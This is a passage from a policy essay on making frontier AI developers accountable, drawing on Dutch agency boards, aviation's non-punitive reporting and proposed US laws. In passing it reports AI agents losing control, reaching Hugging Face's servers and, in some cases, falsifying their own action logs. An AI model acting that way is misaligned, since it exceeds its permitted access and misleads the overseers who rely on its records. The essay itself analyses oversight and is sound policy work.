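| Information | Do elected representatives learn what the actor did and what resulted? | Can the forum tell whether the actor obeyed laws and norms? | Do those involved get an accurate and timely diagnosis? |
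| Debate | Does it concern what the representatives want? | Does it concern compliance with laws and norms? | Is there a continuing discussion of performance with the people affected? |
| Consequences | Can the representatives change the actor's policies or incentives? | Can the forum credibly deter misconduct? | Is the forum strong enough that the actor prepares for it, but safe enough to avoid defensiveness? |
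| Overall effect | Does the actor accept the representatives' right to control it? | Does the actor know that a powerful watchdog is checking it? | Does the actor keep trying to improve? |

Bovens and colleagues tried the tool on the supervisory boards of eight Dutch government agencies, using interviews with around 40 people. The boards met management about every two months. Their members were prominent people whose advice the managers valued, and the boards did well on learning.

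The boards did badly on the other two purposes. They could demand access to an agency's records and buildings to look for abuses, but they hardly ever did. At the social security agency UWV, the board approved general guidelines for moving to a new head office, then failed to check what management spent on it. The cost caused a public scandal in 2004, and the agency's director had to leave. The boards didn't help ministers control the agencies either. One member told the researchers, "I'm not here to help the minister", and in a conflict the boards usually sided with management.

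METR's position at Anthropic is similar in some ways to that of the Dutch boards. It has good access and the company takes its advice seriously, so it probably helps the company learn. It provides better information than the boards do, because it publishes its findings and has publicly disagreed with the company. But it can't deter misconduct, and elected representatives have no say in what it examines. These limits would not be a criticism of METR if another body provided deterrence and democratic control.

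The tool doesn't produce an overall score, because someone has to decide how much each purpose matters. There is a good case for putting learning first when a technology is new and nobody fully understands its failures, but the case is weaker when a company understands a danger and doesn't want to address it.

### How aviation got pilots to report mistakes

Aviation has the best evidence that people report more when they are safe from punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The following April, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, invited pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report hazards. Most aviation organisations opposed the scheme because they distrusted the agency, which could punish the people who reported to it.

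*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how the FAA solved this by bringing in NASA as an "honest broker". NASA had no power to discipline pilots. It received the reports, removed the names and looked for patterns. The FAA also agreed not to discipline anyone involved in an incident that somebody had reported in time, except for crimes, accidents and other serious cases. The designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000. For example, the reports led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet.

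In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this immunity, arguing that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." He said that in 1976 and 1977 it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the agency had completed 324. He also complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

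His opponents had figures too. The chairman of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA found that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the agency hadn't asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Another study found that only about 3% of reports concerned matters on which the FAA might have taken enforcement action. Under a compromise between the two sides, the waiver now protects only the person who files the report, and that person has to prove it was on time.

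The conditions are quite strict. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency waives a fine or suspension only if all of the following are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

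Even then, the FAA may record a violation. It can't use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, but it can act on other evidence. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs through another aircraft's altitude. If the pilot reports this and a controller also noticed it, the FAA can investigate what the controller saw and find a violation, but the pilot keeps flying. A pilot who did it on purpose would get no waiver.

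### What happened when Denmark exposed its reports

In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to reveal the contents of pilots' reports under the freedom of information law. An official at the authority recalled that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level (Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*). Dekker and Laursen write that elsewhere, too, reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential, and drop or stop when legal proceedings threaten to expose the people who filed them.

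In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law. Reporting became compulsory, the authority could no longer disclose reports, and prosecutors could not use a person's own report against them. Two years later, reports of operational problems in flight had increased by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Protection from punishment can't explain all of this increase, because failing to report had become illegal at the same time. The earlier fall is clearer evidence, at least for the effect of confidentiality.

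More reports don't prove that flying became safer, but the Danish authority did use them. It found that private pilots were entering runways when they shouldn't, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen reported that after a campaign, these incidents fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, a study of English hospitals, found that staff reported more where they had less fear of punishment. But reporting rates had no relationship with mortality, and the study advises against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate. Similarly, an AI developer that admits to losing control of its agents five times, compared with the more than 80 times OpenAI admitted to, might be safer or might just be looking less carefully.

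### Why an AI company is not like a pilot

The aviation evidence is about people who make honest mistakes at work. The closest equivalent in AI is an engineer who misconfigures a sandbox, and there is a good case for protecting that engineer from both the employer and the prosecutor. It is much less clear that the company deserves the same protection, because it may profit from a risk that other people bear, whereas a pilot is on board the plane and has a strong reason to want it to be safe.

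*A “Just Culture” Model for Oversight of Potentially High-Risk Life Sciences Research* proposes a national reporting system for biological research that would go further than aviation's by protecting institutions as well as individuals. Without such protection, a university laboratory that fears losing its funding might well keep quiet. An AI developer could argue that it needs the same protection because reporting might hurt its share price, but it also has far more to gain from concealment than a laboratory does.

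Anonymity is also harder to provide. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides the person, because there are many thousands of pilots. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that tens of thousands of agents had been taking a hacking test would identify the company to anyone who follows the industry.

The protection is also narrower than an AI company might hope. Denmark's system covers problems that did not lead to an accident or a serious incident, and the American waiver excludes accidents. A developer whose agent tried to leave a sandbox and failed could argue for similar treatment. OpenAI's agents reached another company's servers, so by aviation's standards the attack on Hugging Face falls well outside the protection.

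People care about how an authority treats them as well as about the penalty. In *Procedural justice for all?*, Woodlock surveyed licensed aircraft maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal, and found that those who thought reports were handled fairly also tended to see the system as legitimate. An AI reporting scheme would need a record of fair treatment before engineers trusted it, and building one might take years.

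### Separating the investigation from the judgement

In aviation, one body encourages people to report their own mistakes and another punishes violations. NASA collects the reports, the FAA enforces the rules, the Safety Board investigates accidents, and courts decide who is liable. The Dutch boards' experience supports separating these roles, because they were supposed to both advise and police the same managers but only advised them.

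In an AI version, an engineer might tell a safety investigator that she switched off some monitoring for a weekend because false alarms had overwhelmed her team. The law would keep her statement out of court. The investigator would publish the finding that false alarms had led staff to disable the monitoring, so that other developers could check their own. The attorney general couldn't use her statement, but could obtain the company's logs and question the manager who had ignored her team's complaints.

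Separating investigation from judgement has drawbacks. Uber's case shows that an excellent investigation may lead to very little if nobody with power acts on its findings. Legal protection for what people tell investigators can also make a later judgement impossible. Two officials made admissions to Australia's anti-corruption commission that no prosecutor could use at trial. A law could reduce this problem by protecting only what people tell the investigator, so that courts could still use existing emails, logs and documents, and by requiring companies to preserve those records from the start.

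A careful lawyer would still worry that a prosecutor could use a published finding to decide where to look, so some companies would disclose less than they could. But California's present arrangement seems worse. The attorney general, who can seek penalties, says he got very little information from OpenAI, and the reviewers who got much more had no power over the company.

### When records change the work

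Investigators and courts both need records, and having to produce them can change how an organisation works. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) call this effect "accountability capture", the term in their paper's title. An organisation first decides which parts of an activity it can record. It then rearranges the activity to produce those records, and its employees begin to work with the records in mind.

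In a survey of 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Some said, for example, that employees had become more thorough. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

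The sample came from an online recruitment platform and covered many industries, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Still, the effect could plausibly arise there. If a law required companies to keep minutes of every meeting about a model's safety, managers could settle difficult questions by phone beforehand. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a company has to report what a risk assessment finds, and no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, the company's safest course is to assess less.

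Laws can limit this by setting minimum standards for assessments and by relying on records that engineers need for their own work. An automatic log of what an agent did is harder to tailor to an auditor than a written justification, although some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. It also helps not to ask for too much. Bovens and colleagues describe an "accountability overload", in which forums take up too much of an organisation's time, judge it by contradictory criteria or hold it to standards that comparable bodies can't meet. OpenAI could plausibly complain of contradictory criteria, because so many states are suing it under their own laws.

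### An investigator with compulsory access

An accident investigator for AI, with a right to documents and witnesses, would address the lack of evidence most directly. In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A similar US body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, began work in 2022 and examined several major hacks, but it could not compel anyone to cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would need subpoena powers and members whom the government can't easily remove.

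The main practical difficulty is finding experts. Few people can reconstruct what 1,200 agents did over several days, and AI companies employ many of them or pay salaries that a public body can't match. The board could borrow specialists from nonprofits and universities, as long as it decided the scope and wrote the report itself. Developers would also reasonably worry about their secrets, but the board could keep technical details confidential without letting the company decide which ones.

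Its findings would also have to reach someone who can use them. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what developers tell them about models in internal use. An agency with little authority may then receive a warning that it is not allowed to share with the officials who could act on it.

### A duty to answer findings

A duty to reply costs less than a new investigator, and Europe's platforms already have such a duty. It would be useful wherever a forum can judge but not act. If the Australian welfare department had been required to publish a reply to each tribunal ruling against it, it would have had to defend averaging in public, which its lawyers were keen to avoid. The same duty could have made NHTSA and Arizona explain publicly why they weren't adopting the Safety Board's recommendations.

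The weakness is that a company can reject every recommendation in a well-written response. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that large companies can easily absorb audits and similar procedures as a cost of doing business, and worried that these procedures displace firmer rules about what companies may do. It preferred inspections in which a regulator checks for a breach of a clear standard, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the algorithms used by the travel website Trivago.

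This criticism is persuasive where nobody acts on the replies. But a duty to reply can exist alongside an inspection, and a regulator can later use a written refusal as evidence.

### Permits and emergency orders

California's road regulator could act quickly against Cruise and Waymo because both needed its permission to operate. A permit for frontier models would supply a forum where none exists and put the burden of proof on the company. But the regulator would need to know what to require. People broadly agree on what it means to drive safely past a construction site, but there is no comparable agreement about when a general-purpose model is safe. A bad test could keep useful models off the market or let dangerous ones through with official approval. Large developers could also afford the process more easily than new competitors.

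Bills in Congress have mostly taken a weaker approach, letting the government stop a model in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations. Such an order would not affect copies that other people have already downloaded, so it suits models that run only on the developer's own computers.

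The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill from that summer, goes much further. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Licensed independent organisations would also continually assess the largest developers. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills for businesses, adds that frontier developers would face yearly outside audits, and that defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million.

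Several of its provisions address gaps in SB 53. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident would not require any harm. One of those three is loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law, rather than the developer, would also set the standard for assessing the developer's safeguards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is very loose, because an assessor who expects AI to cure most cancers could use it to approve almost anything.

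The bill would also override state laws that impose new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which could include much of SB 53. States would keep their consumer protection powers, which are the basis for much of California's and Florida's cases against OpenAI. Replacing several weak forums with a stronger one may be worthwhile, and it would reduce contradictory demands. But if the secretary of commerce chose not to act, a state might no longer have an AI safety law of its own to use.

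None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Liability with compulsory insurance

Strict liability would make a company pay for harm without a long dispute about who was careless, which avoids the problem of many hands. It works only if the company has money. Character.AI's bankruptcy is an argument for adding compulsory insurance, since an insurer can still pay when the company can't. With its own money at stake, an insurer might also inspect a developer's test environment, refuse to cover a model without working monitoring, and charge more after each incident.

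Insurers need a history of losses to set a price, and frontier AI has hardly any. The worst cases could also exceed any policy. American law handles the same problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and capping the industry's total liability, so victims depend on Congress for compensation above the cap. Insurance can also make the insured less careful, and it spreads the cost over shareholders and other customers, while the person who made the decision may lose nothing. Victims can receive an insurer's payment without learning why the harm happened.

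### Certification by executives

Personal certification is a remedy when the consequences of a decision don't reach the person who made it. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly sign a false certificate can go to prison. An AI law could require something similar. If an Anthropic executive had been required to certify every quarter that the company's bioweapon filters were running on all the traffic they should cover, somebody would probably have checked the contractors' chats much sooner.

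People can also sign for decisions they haven't properly reviewed. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a system that let them reject claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A doctor was formally responsible for every refusal, but nobody can judge a medical claim in that time. AI makes this worse because it multiplies the decisions without giving the reviewer more time. An executive who signs for thousands of AI agents would be in much the same position.

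Companies might also appoint a junior "responsible officer" to take the blame, as Uber's operator took it without having that title. A chief executive who faces prison for an honest error may prefer not to hear bad news, which brings back the problem of candour. The certificate should therefore cover a few specific facts that the signer can check, such as whether the monitoring was on and who approved an exception. The penalty should apply to knowing falsehoods, not to mistakes, and the signer should have the authority to stop the release.
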